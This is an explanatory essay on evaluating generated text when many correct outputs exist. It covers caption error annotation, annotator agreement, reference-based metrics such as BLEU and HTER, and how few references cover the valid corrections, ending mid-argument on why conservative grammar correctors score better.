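# Evaluating generated text when no single correct description exists

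## What makes a generated description hard to mark right or wrong?

Natural language generation programs produce text, such as translations, summaries, weather reports or descriptions of pictures. Researchers usually evaluate such a program by comparing its output with a correct answer written in advance, and the closer the match, the higher the score. This method suits questions with one correct answer, such as a sum or the name of a capital city, but works badly for descriptions because people can describe the same thing correctly in many ways, most of which nobody has written down.

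Consider a photograph that van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017), in *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, used in a study of computer-written captions. A woman in a black shirt and a red skirt stands in front of a building. Each of these sentences is true of it:

- A woman in a black shirt is standing in front of a building.
- A woman wearing a black top stands before a building.
- A woman in a red skirt is standing in front of a building.

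The captioning program had produced a different sentence, "A woman in a red shirt is standing in front of a building", which is false.

A *reference* is a text that people accept as correct and compare generated texts with. Any of the three true sentences could serve as one. The photograph's *set of valid texts* contains every text that would be correct for it, written or unwritten. In *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, Gatt and Krahmer (2018) call the range of possible outputs open-ended even for one input and one program.

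### Why the correct text is not unique

The black-shirt and black-top sentences report the same facts in different words. This often happens in translation too. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report on a talk by the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones, records an objection from the discussion that no single human translation can be the standard, because several translators will render a text differently and all of them correctly. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues still based a scoring method on human translations in *BLEU* (2002), but they note that a program that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia".

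The red-skirt sentence differs from the other two in what it mentions. Choosing which facts to include is called *content selection*, and Gatt and Krahmer trace the distinction between this and choosing how to word them back to at least 1977. In their example from a neonatal ward, a heart monitor records far more than anyone wants to read, and which events belong in the report depends partly on whether a doctor, a nurse or a parent will read it. An instruction to describe a photograph doesn't specify a reader, so the writer has little help in choosing whether to mention the shirt or the skirt.

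People who produce captions in bulk now explicitly ask for variety in both wording and focus. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) prompts a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) to write five captions of one image that are all correct "but with different wording or focus". It also uses a companion prompt to get five false captions, each with at least one important visual detail changed so that a careful viewer can see the mistake.

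Even when a description is clearly wrong, there can be more than one good *error annotation*, a label that says what is wrong with it. The red-shirt sentence has two good candidates. If the program got the colour wrong, the repair is "black shirt". If it got the garment wrong, the repair is "red skirt". Van Miltenburg and Elliott treat error annotation as a way to gauge how far a generated description is from the closest accurate alternative, but here two accurate alternatives are equally close, each one word away. Two annotators can therefore look at the same photograph, agree that the sentence is false, and record different errors without either having overlooked anything. The sentence as a whole fails to match the picture, and an annotator can assign the error to a particular word only after choosing which true sentence to compare it with.

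A description can still be wrong when no single correct one exists. Van Miltenburg and Elliott call a description accurate if it is congruent with the image, even if it is not the best or most complete one, and "red shirt" fails that standard. People can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that anybody can reject the label "strawberry" for a photograph of a tree without knowing the tree's species.

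### Ambiguity, subjectivity and plain error

Two people can label the same item differently without either making a mistake. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects, distinguish several causes of disagreement. An *error* occurs when an annotator does not follow the instructions, perhaps because of fatigue or a wish to finish a paid task quickly. *Ambiguity* means that the instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label, while *impossibility* means that the data itself is insufficient. *Subjectivity* means that the label depends on the annotator's own values, feelings or beliefs.

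Earlier work mostly did not separate ambiguity from impossibility. It called a task or an item ambiguous if it allowed several readings, and this wider sense is convenient for descriptions. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem. An annotator who marks the red-shirt sentence as a mistake about the woman's gender has made an error. One who hesitates between colour and garment has found a gap in the instructions that a better rule could close. But if the photograph ended at the woman's waist, no rule would reveal whether she wore a skirt or a dress. Subjectivity also plays a part, since one person may find the bright skirt the obvious thing to mention while another may not care about clothes at all.

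Closing a gap with a rule also has limits. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes two styles of annotation, which it credits to Röttger and colleagues. Descriptive projects encourage annotators to record their differing beliefs, while prescriptive projects make everyone apply the belief in the guidelines. A prescriptive guideline could tell annotators always to mark the colour as the error. They would then agree about the red shirt, but "red skirt" would remain an equally good correction, so the rule would only make the annotations consistent.

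Raters can legitimately disagree on many examples. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between model answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Many projects nevertheless reduce the ratings to a *gold label*, a single rating that everyone afterwards treats as correct. Harvey and colleagues report that managers of annotation projects often take low agreement for carelessness and refuse to pay large groups of workers, even where the task itself probably caused the disagreement.

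It is difficult to tell from labels alone whether they vary because of ambiguity, subjectivity or error. One approach is to have the same person label the same item twice. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) associates ambiguity with variation both within and between annotators, and subjectivity with variation between them. Careless errors can also make one person's labels vary, so the repeat test is better at identifying subjectivity than at separating ambiguity from error. Few researchers run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting one among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. *Revisiting Active Learning* also acknowledges that the reasoning is circular, because researchers infer that a task is subjective from the variation in its labels, then use that assumption to decide how much of the variation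 to excuse.

### Scoring with and without references

A *reference-based* metric scores a generated text by its likeness to one or more references. The likeness stands in for quality, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, put it. Three of these metrics turn up again and again:

- BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues devised for translation, measures how many of the generated text's words and short word sequences also occur in the references, and lowers the score of texts that are too short.
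- Meteor, as Gatt and Krahmer summarise it, matches single words, with options for accepting near-synonyms and different endings of the same word, and balances precision against recall.
- *ROUGE* (2004), designed for summaries, counts the word sequences and word pairs that a generated summary shares with human ones, with the emphasis on how much of the human text reappears.

Precision and recall are general measures of overlap between what a system produced and what somebody was looking for:

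precision = matching items ÷ all items produced

recall = matching items ÷ all items in the reference

If the 13-word black-shirt sentence is the only reference and each item is a single word, the other sentences score as follows.

| Sentence | True? | Matching words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman in a red shirt is standing in front of a building | No | 12 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
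| A woman in a red skirt is standing in front of a building | Yes | 11 | 11/13 = 0.85 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| A woman wearing a black top stands before a building | Yes | 6 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/13 = 0.46 |

The false sentence gets the highest score. Adding the red-skirt sentence as a second reference makes this slightly worse, because BLEU counts a word as a match if it occurs in any reference. "Red" now matches one reference and "shirt" the other, which gives the false sentence a perfect word precision of 13/13. Scoring longer sequences helps a little, but only one of the sentence's twelve pairs of neighbouring words, "red shirt", is missing from both references. Papineni and colleagues did not intend BLEU for single sentences. They expected such errors to cancel out over a whole test collection, with several translators' styles among the references.

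Recall has a different problem when there are several references. Papineni and colleagues give the example of three, "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recovers more of the reference words than "I always do", but it is plainly the worse translation. The references are alternatives, so a good text should resemble one of them rather than cover them all. BLEU therefore leaves out recall and penalizes short texts instead.

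*Reference-free* metrics compare the generated text with the input, here the photograph, instead of with a model answer. Some are trained to predict human ratings. Others convert the image and caption into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. Increasingly, the evaluator is a *model judge*, a language model that rates another model's output. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links interest in such methods to the fact that a few references cannot cover all the possible outputs of an open-ended task.

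Dropping the reference deals with differences in wording much better than differences in content. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (2026) illustrates this, although it keeps a reference caption in a reduced role. It instructs a model judge to treat the image as the main source of truth, use the caption only as a guide to meaning, and not penalize harmless paraphrases. A description that says "black top" should therefore not lose marks for its wording. But the judge must also deduct marks for "missing major salient content", and a person or model still has to decide whether a red skirt counts as major.

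### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers also need to know how far two annotators agree with each other. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would still coincide some of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get pₑ, one multiplies the proportion of items that each annotator put in a given category, then adds up the products for all categories. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

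Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 descriptions and each calls half of the descriptions accurate, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.8. If each calls only a tenth of them accurate, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.44 even though the annotators still agree on 90 descriptions.

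Kappa assumes that each annotator puts each item in exactly one category. This works for a verdict of accurate or inaccurate, but less well when an annotator may attach several error labels to one sentence. One option then is to treat one person's labels as the reference and calculate precision and recall against them. None of these measures establishes that the labels are correct. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can agree because they have misread an instruction in the same way. For tasks in which people write new text, agreement may mean little.

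### Judging a text by itself or by its effect

The remaining distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic criteria, comes from Karen Spärck Jones and Julia Galliers. Their technical report *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Spärck Jones, 1993), which later became a book, argued that evaluation must take account of a system's task and setting. The book, as quoted in *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, relates intrinsic criteria to a system's objective and extrinsic criteria to its function, meaning its role among the people and equipment around it. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one.

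The line between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation depends on what counts as the system. If the system includes both the program and its editors, how fast they finish a translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the extrinsic question is whether the translation is useful to someone scanning the literature. Later writers drew the line more firmly. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) define *intrinsic evaluation* as judging a text by itself, using human ratings or automatic metrics, and *extrinsic evaluation* as measuring how the text affects people performing a task. Gatt and Krahmer illustrate this with weather reports for an offshore oil platform, where intrinsic evaluation checks whether a report is readable and correct, and extrinsic evaluation checks whether it helps the engineers plan drilling and maintenance. Comparing a text with a reference is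 intrinsic, as is most published evaluation. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which about 75% of published systems relied on intrinsic evaluation, and their informal impression was that the share in recent papers was 90% or more.

Sparck Jones tied the distinction to the lack of a unique right answer. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), she wrote that there are "no correct outputs for a summarising system, only utility judgements". In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she extended the point to translation, arguing that language offers so many ways of expressing a thing that even a "literal" translation has no clear definition, and that assessment depends on what human judges find acceptable. She advised looking at a system's role in its setting.

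The effect can be on another system rather than a human reader. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe testing a grammatical analyser by checking whether a question-answering search engine gives better answers with it than without it, or than with a rival analyser. Annotations can be tested in the same way, since people collect them for a purpose. Van Miltenburg and Elliott reasoned that different choices about how to describe an image may be equally valid, so they asked how useful their error labels were for guiding the development of better models.

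## What happened when two people marked errors in the same image descriptions?

The sentence about the woman in the red shirt comes from a set of 1,014 machine-written descriptions that van Miltenburg and Elliott checked by hand. They trained the captioning program, which followed a 2015 design, on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. It performed poorly by later standards: 812 of its descriptions (80%) contained a mistake, and 264 (26%) had no apparent connection with the photograph. Current programs make different mistakes, which *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test set of captions from recent models, describes as often subtle and hard to notice at first glance. The 2017 error rates are therefore out of date, but the difficulty two annotators had in labelling the errors is still relevant.

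### Twenty types of error

Van Miltenburg and Elliott read through the program's output and drew up 20 types of error in four groups:

- *People*: age, gender, type of clothing, colour of clothing.
- *Subject*: the description picks the wrong thing in the picture, takes it for something that looks similar, names something absent, or adds something absent to a correct subject.
- *Object*: the same four types, for the grammatical object.
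- *General*: stance, activity, position, number, scene or event, the colour of anything except clothes, other mistakes, and "generally unrelated".

An annotator first decided whether a description was accurate. If it wasn't, the annotator had to imagine the closest valid description and tick every type of error that separated the two. If the description needed too many changes, the annotator was supposed to label it "generally unrelated" instead. The guidelines set no firm limit. The usual threshold was more than two or three types of error, but annotators were otherwise left to use their intuition.

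One annotator marked the whole set and recorded 1,265 errors, an average of 1.56 per inaccurate description. Apart from "generally unrelated", the most common types were colour of clothing (195), activity (168), type of clothing (104) and gender (98). The two clothing errors make up 30% of the specific labels, so confusing one with the other could affect a good part of the data.

### Agreement that a description is wrong

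A second annotator labelled a random 100 of the descriptions. The first annotator had called 86 of these inaccurate and the second called 81 inaccurate, with 79 in common. That leaves 12 that both called accurate and nine on which they differed. Cohen's kappa follows from these counts:

pₒ = (79 + 12) ÷ 100 = 0.91

pₑ = (0.86 × 0.81) + (0.14 × 0.19) = 0.7232

κ = (0.91 − 0.7232) ÷ (1 − 0.7232) ≈ 0.67

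Bad descriptions were so common that two people giving verdicts at random in these proportions would have agreed on about 72 of the 100. The nine actual disagreements are about a third of the roughly 28 expected by chance.

Verdicts of this kind can be even more reliable. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators marked a model's answers to questions about images as correct or incorrect, and pairs of them agreed 98.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.86. Annotators know from the question which detail to check, whereas in a free description they have to consider every detail.

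### Disagreement about what is wrong

The two annotators agreed on 91% of the verdicts about whether a description was accurate, but they agreed much less on the types of error. Van Miltenburg and Elliott took the 79 descriptions that both annotators had called inaccurate and counted how many of one person's labels the other had also chosen. Precision was 0.54 and recall 0.55, so the annotators matched on only about half of the labels. Some of those matches must have been luck, since precision and recall don't correct for chance.

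The two measures differ only in whose labels they divide by, and the two figures are nearly equal. If the researchers pooled the labels over all 79 descriptions, the annotators must therefore have ticked almost the same number in total. They apparently saw about the same amount of error but labeled it differently.

Precision and recall for the red-shirt sentence can both be zero even if neither annotator makes a mistake. If one ticks colour of clothing and the other ticks type of clothing, they have no label in common.

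### Distance to the nearest valid text

A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let *g* be the generated text and *V* the set of valid texts for the photograph. Let *d*(*g*, *v*) be the number of changes that turn *g* into a valid text *v*. The distance of *g* from correctness is then

D(g) = the smallest value of d(g, v) for any v in V

For the red-shirt sentence *g*, D(g) is 1, and both the black-shirt sentence and the red-skirt sentence are at that distance. An annotator's labels describe what must change to turn *g* into one of these texts, so {colour of clothing} and {type of clothing} are both correct, even though D(g) has only one value.

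Combining the labels doesn't fix the annotation, because someone who changed both the colour and the garment would write "a woman in a black skirt", which is false. The labels are alternatives, and each makes sense only with the correction it came from.

An instruction to mark as little text as possible doesn't settle whether to mark "red" or "shirt" either, because each is one word. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a system for finding unsupported passages in text about images, gives a model this kind of instruction, telling it to mark the smallest piece of text that contains the error.

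The definition itself causes two further difficulties. Annotators can search only the members of *V* that occur to them, and van Miltenburg and Elliott didn't specify how much weight each change should carry, though their guidelines suggest that a wrong verb damages a description more than a wrong item of clothing does. The missing weights matter most near the limit for "generally unrelated". If one annotator gives a description there that label and another ticks three specific errors, their annotations again have nothing in common, although both may think equally badly of the description.

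The guidelines do include a rule for one case where two repairs are equally plausible. If a description says a man is sitting on a bench when he is sitting on a chair, the annotator must tick "similar object", even if the photograph also contains a bench and the error could be that the program put the man in the wrong place. This rule makes annotations more consistent for one recurring confusion. The guidelines have no such rule for shirts and skirts, and it's hard to see how anyone could write one for every pair of equally plausible repairs.

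### Carelessness or a different repair

Van Miltenburg and Elliott attribute the low agreement to the many ways of correcting a description. Their figures fit this explanation, but can't show how much of the disagreement came from valid alternatives and how much from carelessness.

A rough calculation suggests that two-way ties don't explain all of the disagreement. Suppose every description needed exactly one label, a share *t* of them had two equally near repairs, and each annotator chose between these at random. The annotators would then match on 1 − *t*/2 of the descriptions, so a match rate of 0.55 would require *t* to be 0.9, which seems too high. Ties among three or more repairs and the vague limit for "generally unrelated" would both lower the required share, so this is only a reason for suspicion. Some of the remaining disagreement may well be plain error.

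The missing piece of evidence is the repair that each annotator had in mind. A better check would have both annotators write out the corrected sentence next to their labels. A third person, who doesn't know who wrote what, would then decide whether each correction is true of the photograph and count the changes. For the red-shirt sentence the possible results look like this:

| One annotator's repair | The other's repair | Finding |
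|---|---|---|
| black shirt | red skirt | Both true, one change each: a valid difference |
| black shirt | blue shirt | One repair is false: a mistake |
| black shirt | black shirt and red skirt | Both true, but one annotator missed a nearer text |
| black shirt, labelled "colour of clothing" | black shirt, labelled "colour" | Same repair, but one annotator used the label for things other than clothes |

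Only the first row supports the explanation that several descriptions are valid. Better training could reduce the mistakes and missed repairs, and clearer definitions could reduce the mislabelling.

Translation researchers already collect this kind of record. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators highlighted the faulty words, then submitted a corrected translation with as few edits as possible. They could also add comments, which the researchers consulted when a marking looked irregular. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tests whether annotators are consistent with themselves by measuring whether they mark the same error in the same way when it appears in several programs' translations of one sentence. An annotator who marks the colour as wrong once and the garment the next time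 isn't following a settled preference.

### Writing the target down

The idea of writing out the repair is older than the image study. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, made it part of the score. They began with the *translation edit rate*, or TER:

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the references

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words, and every edit counts equally. TER counts the edits needed to match the nearest reference. In one of the paper's examples, a translation begins "This week the Saudis denied" and the 13-word reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week". The translation needs four edits, a rate of 31%, although the only fact it lacks is that the New York Times is American.

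*Human-targeted TER*, or HTER, uses a reference that a person creates for each output. An editor changes the program's output until it is fluent and has the same meaning as the existing references, trying to make as few edits as possible. The score is the edit rate between the original output and the edited version. Snover and colleagues describe the goal as finding the closest reference among all the fluent ones with the right meaning, which is the nearest member of *V*.

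They tried this on 100 Arabic sentences that two programs had translated into English. The average edit rate was 49.6% against four ready-made references and 33.5% against one targeted reference. About a third of the apparent error was therefore only a difference from the ready-made references. HTER's correlation with the average of two judges' ratings was 0.63, higher than the 0.48 correlation between the two judges' ratings.

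With this method, the red-shirt sentence gets the same score whether an editor writes "black shirt" or "red skirt", because the edit rate is 1/13, or 7.7%, in both cases. Anyone labeling the error can also see which text the editor intended, but the labels can still differ because editors may choose different corrections.

The score also depends on the editor's skill. No editor can consider every valid text, and one who writes a correct text that is further from the output than necessary makes the output seem worse than it is. Snover and colleagues coached their editors to minimise edits because they expected people without that incentive to take shortcuts, such as copying a ready-made reference. In an earlier trial with more experienced editors, targeted references had cut the edit rate by 50%, compared with 33% in the later study. Scores from the two editors who worked on each sentence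 still varied, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

Editors can also be too lenient with faulty text. To catch this, a different group of editors checked the new references without seeing the program's output. They changed 0.63 words per sentence on average, almost always to fix small oversights such as verb agreement, and the edit rates rose. This second pass corrects carelessness and leaves valid word choices alone, so it comes close to separating the two, which the image study did not do.

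Editors agree less when the text is worse. In *Edit Distance* (2006), Przybocki, Sanders and Le at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had five editors correct three programs' translations of the same ten news documents. The editors' totals ranged from 584 to 649 edits for the best program, a spread of 11% of the average, and from 962 to 1,178 for the worst, a spread of 20%. They remark that noisier text leaves "more room for clever editing". The 2017 image descriptions must also have left a lot of room for different edits, since a quarter of them were unrelated to the picture.

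Similar totals don't mean that editors change the same words. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) compares the changes that six editors made to the same machine translations, treating one editor's changes as a prediction of another's. It reports the result as *F1*, a single figure that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The average was 0.39 for translations into Italian and 0.43 for Dutch. We would expect this pattern if the number of changes needed to reach the nearest valid text is fairly stable but the choice of changes varies. Totals over many sentences can also look alike, however, because differences on individual sentences cancel out.

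An edit is not always an error, either. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation Errors in English and Iraqi Arabic*, Condon, Parvaz and colleagues used the HTER procedure to label types of error, reasoning that what counts as an error depends on what one accepts as correct. Their annotators dismissed many of the remaining edits as insignificant, such as a missing article or "guard" for "guards". They judged only about half of the edits to be real errors in translations into Arabic, and about two thirds in translations into English. Even with a target translation to compare against, someone has to decide which differences matter. Pairs of annotators resolved their disagreements through discussion, so the study has one agreed set of labels but no measure of how often they had independently chosen the same one.

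### Agreement on error spans

In most detailed evaluations of translation, people now mark *error spans*, the stretches of text that contain a mistake. Under one common scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators give each span a category and a severity. Under a simpler one, Error Span Annotation (ESA), they leave out the category and give the text an overall score. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that Cohen's kappa doesn't fit such data, because it needs a fixed list of items and two people may mark different numbers of spans in different places. Researchers mostly report F1 instead.

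Three recent studies give figures for human annotators. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, analysed markings from the 2023 and 2025 rounds of the main translation conference. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, worked with professional translators on news. Kasner and colleagues had seven members of their team mark 12 texts that models wrote from data such as weather records.

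| Study | What counts as a match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Almaghout and colleagues, 2023 data | Spans share at least one character | 0.51 |
| Almaghout and colleagues, 2025 data | Spans share at least one character | 0.45 |
| Kasner and colleagues | Overlapping characters, same category | 0.44 |
| Riley and colleagues | Same characters, half credit if severity differs | 0.31–0.35 |

The 2017 labels would score about 0.54 on this scale. The comparison is loose, since van Miltenburg and Elliott's annotators ticked types of error without having to locate them, but annotators still disagree after nearly a decade of more elaborate schemes.

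Asking annotators for more detail lowers agreement further. In the 2023 data, Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of 0.37 for spans that both people called mistranslations, the most frequent category, and 0.18 for grammar. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which studies text about images, therefore separately measures agreement on whether a text contains an unsupported claim, what kind it is, and where it is. Even agreeing on whether a text contains an error can be hard. The 2023 translations were long and often nearly perfect, and agreement on which passages were free of errors was only 0.10 because annotators differed over whether slight blemishes counted.

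Annotators agreed very closely where the instructions determined the score. In the 2025 data, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, and annotators had to score translations in the wrong variety as zero. Krippendorff's alpha for their scores exceeded 0.90.

Some of the disagreement over spans certainly arises because annotators miss errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had annotators with stricter qualifications re-mark English–Russian translations from the 2024 conference, using almost the same ESA procedure. The original annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and found 0.65 errors per passage. The new group spent about two and a half minutes and found 3.34. Professional translators using a more detailed scheme spent over six minutes and found 4.66. When two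 people mark so few of the errors, they will often disagree because each missed errors the other found.

Other marks are wrong. Kasner and colleagues rechecked 108 marks made by paid online workers who had passed a qualifying test. The team judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect, found 17 in the wrong category, and could not decide on 7. Only one team member checked each mark, so each verdict is also one person's opinion. Still, the results suggest that attributing disagreements too readily to valid differences would excuse many real mistakes.

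Riley and colleagues came closest to separating the causes of disagreement. Three translators marked each text. Later, one reviewed their own marks and the other two reviewed each other's, without knowing whose marks they had. Reviewers of their own work deleted 10–11% of the marks and added new ones amounting to 30–41% of the original number, so they had missed many errors the first time. Reviewers of a colleague's work deleted 21–25%. The extra deletions are a rough measure of how much people differ from each other beyond their own inconsistency. This measure is probably too low, because some reviewers accepted marks too readily. When the researchers planted fake error marks, reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other.

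After these reviews, F1 between separate groups of translators rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39. The second look fixed some oversights, but most of the disagreement remained. The translators had marked errors without writing corrections, so the rest could come from mistakes left after both passes or from different corrections that were equally good.

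## How many texts can be correct, and what do scores lose when references cover only a few?

Some tasks allow far more variety among correct texts than others. A translator has to keep to the meaning of the original, whereas someone in a conversation can say almost anything that follows from the last remark. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) took six tasks with existing collections of several references per input and measured how much the references for one input differ in meaning.

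The measurement relies on an *embedding model*, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 if the texts are identical and would be 0 if they had nothing in common. For N references, Chitale and colleagues put all the pairwise similarities in an N × N matrix, divide it by N and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. One dominant eigenvalue means that the references nearly coincide, while several of equal size mean that they spread out in different directions. The *von Neumann entropy* turns this into one figure:

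S = −(λ₁ log₂ λ₁ + … + λₙ log₂ λₙ)

Suppose an input has two references with a similarity of 0.6. After division by 2, the matrix has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so

S = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Two identical references would give 0 bits, and two completely unrelated ones 1 bit. In practice, even texts about different things get somewhat similar lists, so S can't reach its maximum. Chitale and colleagues therefore divide S by the average entropy of N random texts from the same task. If two random texts typically had a similarity of 0.4, their entropy would be 0.88 bits, and the example's normalised entropy would be 0.72 ÷ 0.88 = 0.82.

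| Task | Normalised entropy | Median references per input |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.15 | 2 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.35 | 3 |
| Peer review of papers | 0.61 | 4 |
| Image captioning | 0.62 | 5 |
| Story writing | 0.90 | 3 |
| Dialogue | 0.92 | 5 |

The captions describe photographs from Flickr30K, the collection van Miltenburg and Elliott used to train their program. Five people described one photograph of a dog in the snow. One called the dog's ball orange and another called it red. Two others left out its colour but wrote that it was flattened or punctured, and the fifth mentioned only a dog, a ball and snow. Captions like these overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable, which is consistent with a place in the middle of the scale.

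These figures depend on the embedding model, and they measure how far meanings spread, not how many valid texts there are. Two translations with hardly a word in common can have nearly the same embedding. Translation can therefore have very low entropy and still allow an enormous number of wordings, and BLEU and similar metrics compare wordings. The figures also depend on the pool of random texts used for normalisation. If all the texts in a task resemble each other, as reviews of machine-learning papers may well do, the random texts will have low entropy too, and dividing by it raises the figure.

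### Fifty corrections of one sentence

Grammar correction seems to have few right answers, because the writer has already decided what to say. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, tried to count them. They took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from essays by learners of English and collected 50 corrections of each from native speakers. They told the native speakers to correct only where necessary and not for style.

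One learner wrote "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease". The 50 corrections include 44 different sentences, and the most common one occurs only four times. Some people changed "possibilities" to "chance", "risk" or "likelihood", some changed "to have" to "of having", and some rebuilt the whole sentence. This was one of the most varied cases, but corrections of the other sentences also varied a lot.

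Fifty corrections can't show every possibility, so Choshen and Abend estimated the rest with a statistical method that geneticists use to work out how many variants of a gene nobody has observed yet. It gave these averages per sentence:

| How many people would write the correction | Number of such corrections | Their share of everything people write |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% | 8.7 | 58% |
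| At least 0.1% | 74 | 75% |
| Any number | 1,351 | 100% |

A few common corrections account for over half of what people write, followed by a very long tail of rare ones. The total of 1,351 is the least certain figure in the table, because a sample of 50 gives little information about the rarest corrections. The last 1,277 or so share 25% of the probability, so about one person in 5,000 would write any given one of them. For scoring, the important finding is that a quarter of the probability lies in corrections too rare to collect, which would hold whether there were 500 of them or 5,000.

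The tail could also consist of mistakes, so Choshen and Abend asked three people to judge whether the corrections were valid. Frequency made little difference, and even the rarest corrections were judged valid 78% of the time. Some of the tail is certainly wrong. One of the 50 corrections above contains "may have be prone", which is no more grammatical than the original. But even if 22% of all 1,351 corrections were invalid, more than 1,000 valid ones would remain.

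Simplifying a sentence leaves even more freedom. For 47 sentences, the same method gave an average of 2,636 simplifications per sentence. Those that at least one person in a thousand would write had a combined probability of only 42%. When Choshen and Abend collected 150 simplifications of a single sentence, 126 occurred just once.

### Reference coverage

How much a score loses depends on how likely a valid text is to be among the references. Let p(v) be the probability that a person would write v, for each text v in the set V of valid texts. *Reference coverage* is the probability that a new text, drawn from V with these probabilities, exactly matches one of the references. For a given set of references, it is the sum of p(v) over the distinct references.

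The expected coverage of M references follows in two steps. A single reference differs from v with probability 1 − p(v), so all M of them miss v with probability (1 − p(v))ᴹ. Weighting each text by how often it comes up gives

C(M) = sum over all v in V of p(v) × [1 − (1 − p(v))ᴹ]

Now take a correction program that produces a valid sentence with probability A, and assume that its valid sentences vary in the same way as people's. If a sentence counts as correct only when it matches a reference, the program's expected score is A × C(M), and the bias is

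A − A × C(M) = A × (1 − C(M))

The number of test sentences doesn't appear in this formula. A larger test makes the estimate more precise, but only more references reduce its bias.

Adding references increases coverage slowly when many of the correct texts are rare. Suppose a sentence has one popular correction that 40% of people would write and 600 others that 0.1% each would write. Expected coverage is 16% with one reference, 26% with two and 41% with 20. By then the popular correction is almost certainly among the references, and each new one adds at most 0.1 percentage points. A hundred references would reach 46%, and 90% coverage would take about 1,800.

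The estimates from real sentences are similar. A perfect corrector, whose every sentence is valid, would get an accuracy of about 0.5 with 20 references, and the twentieth reference adds 0.004. Choshen and Abend also tried a more lenient measure that checks only which words the corrector changed, not what it changed them to. With ten references, the perfect corrector still scored only 0.54. People who agree that a sentence is wrong evidently also differ over which words to replace, as the annotators of the image descriptions did.

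Most researchers in grammar correction use a measure that gives partial credit. It splits each correction into separate edits and calculates precision and recall over the edits, using whichever reference gives the best result for the sentence. The final figure is F₀.₅, which gives precision more weight than recall on the grounds that a false correction annoys a writer more than a missed error:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR ÷ (0.25P + R)

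With two references, the usual number in that field's main test, the perfect corrector scored 0.42. Two real programs from 2016 scored higher.

### When leaving an error alone scores better

Choshen and Abend found that all the programs they examined, including those two, changed far less than people did. People changed exactly six words in 36 sentences, while no program did so in more than five. A program that makes only a few safe edits avoids most of the cases in which a valid correction is missing from the references.

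A short calculation shows why this pays. Suppose a program suspects that a phrase is wrong. Let p(detect) be the probability that the suspicion is right, and p(correct) the probability that the program's best correction is valid. If it leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit only when the phrase was fine after all, which has probability 1 − p(detect). If it corrects the phrase, it gets credit only when the correction is valid and also among the references. Leaving the phrase alone is therefore the better bet when

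p(correct) × coverage < 1 − p(detect)

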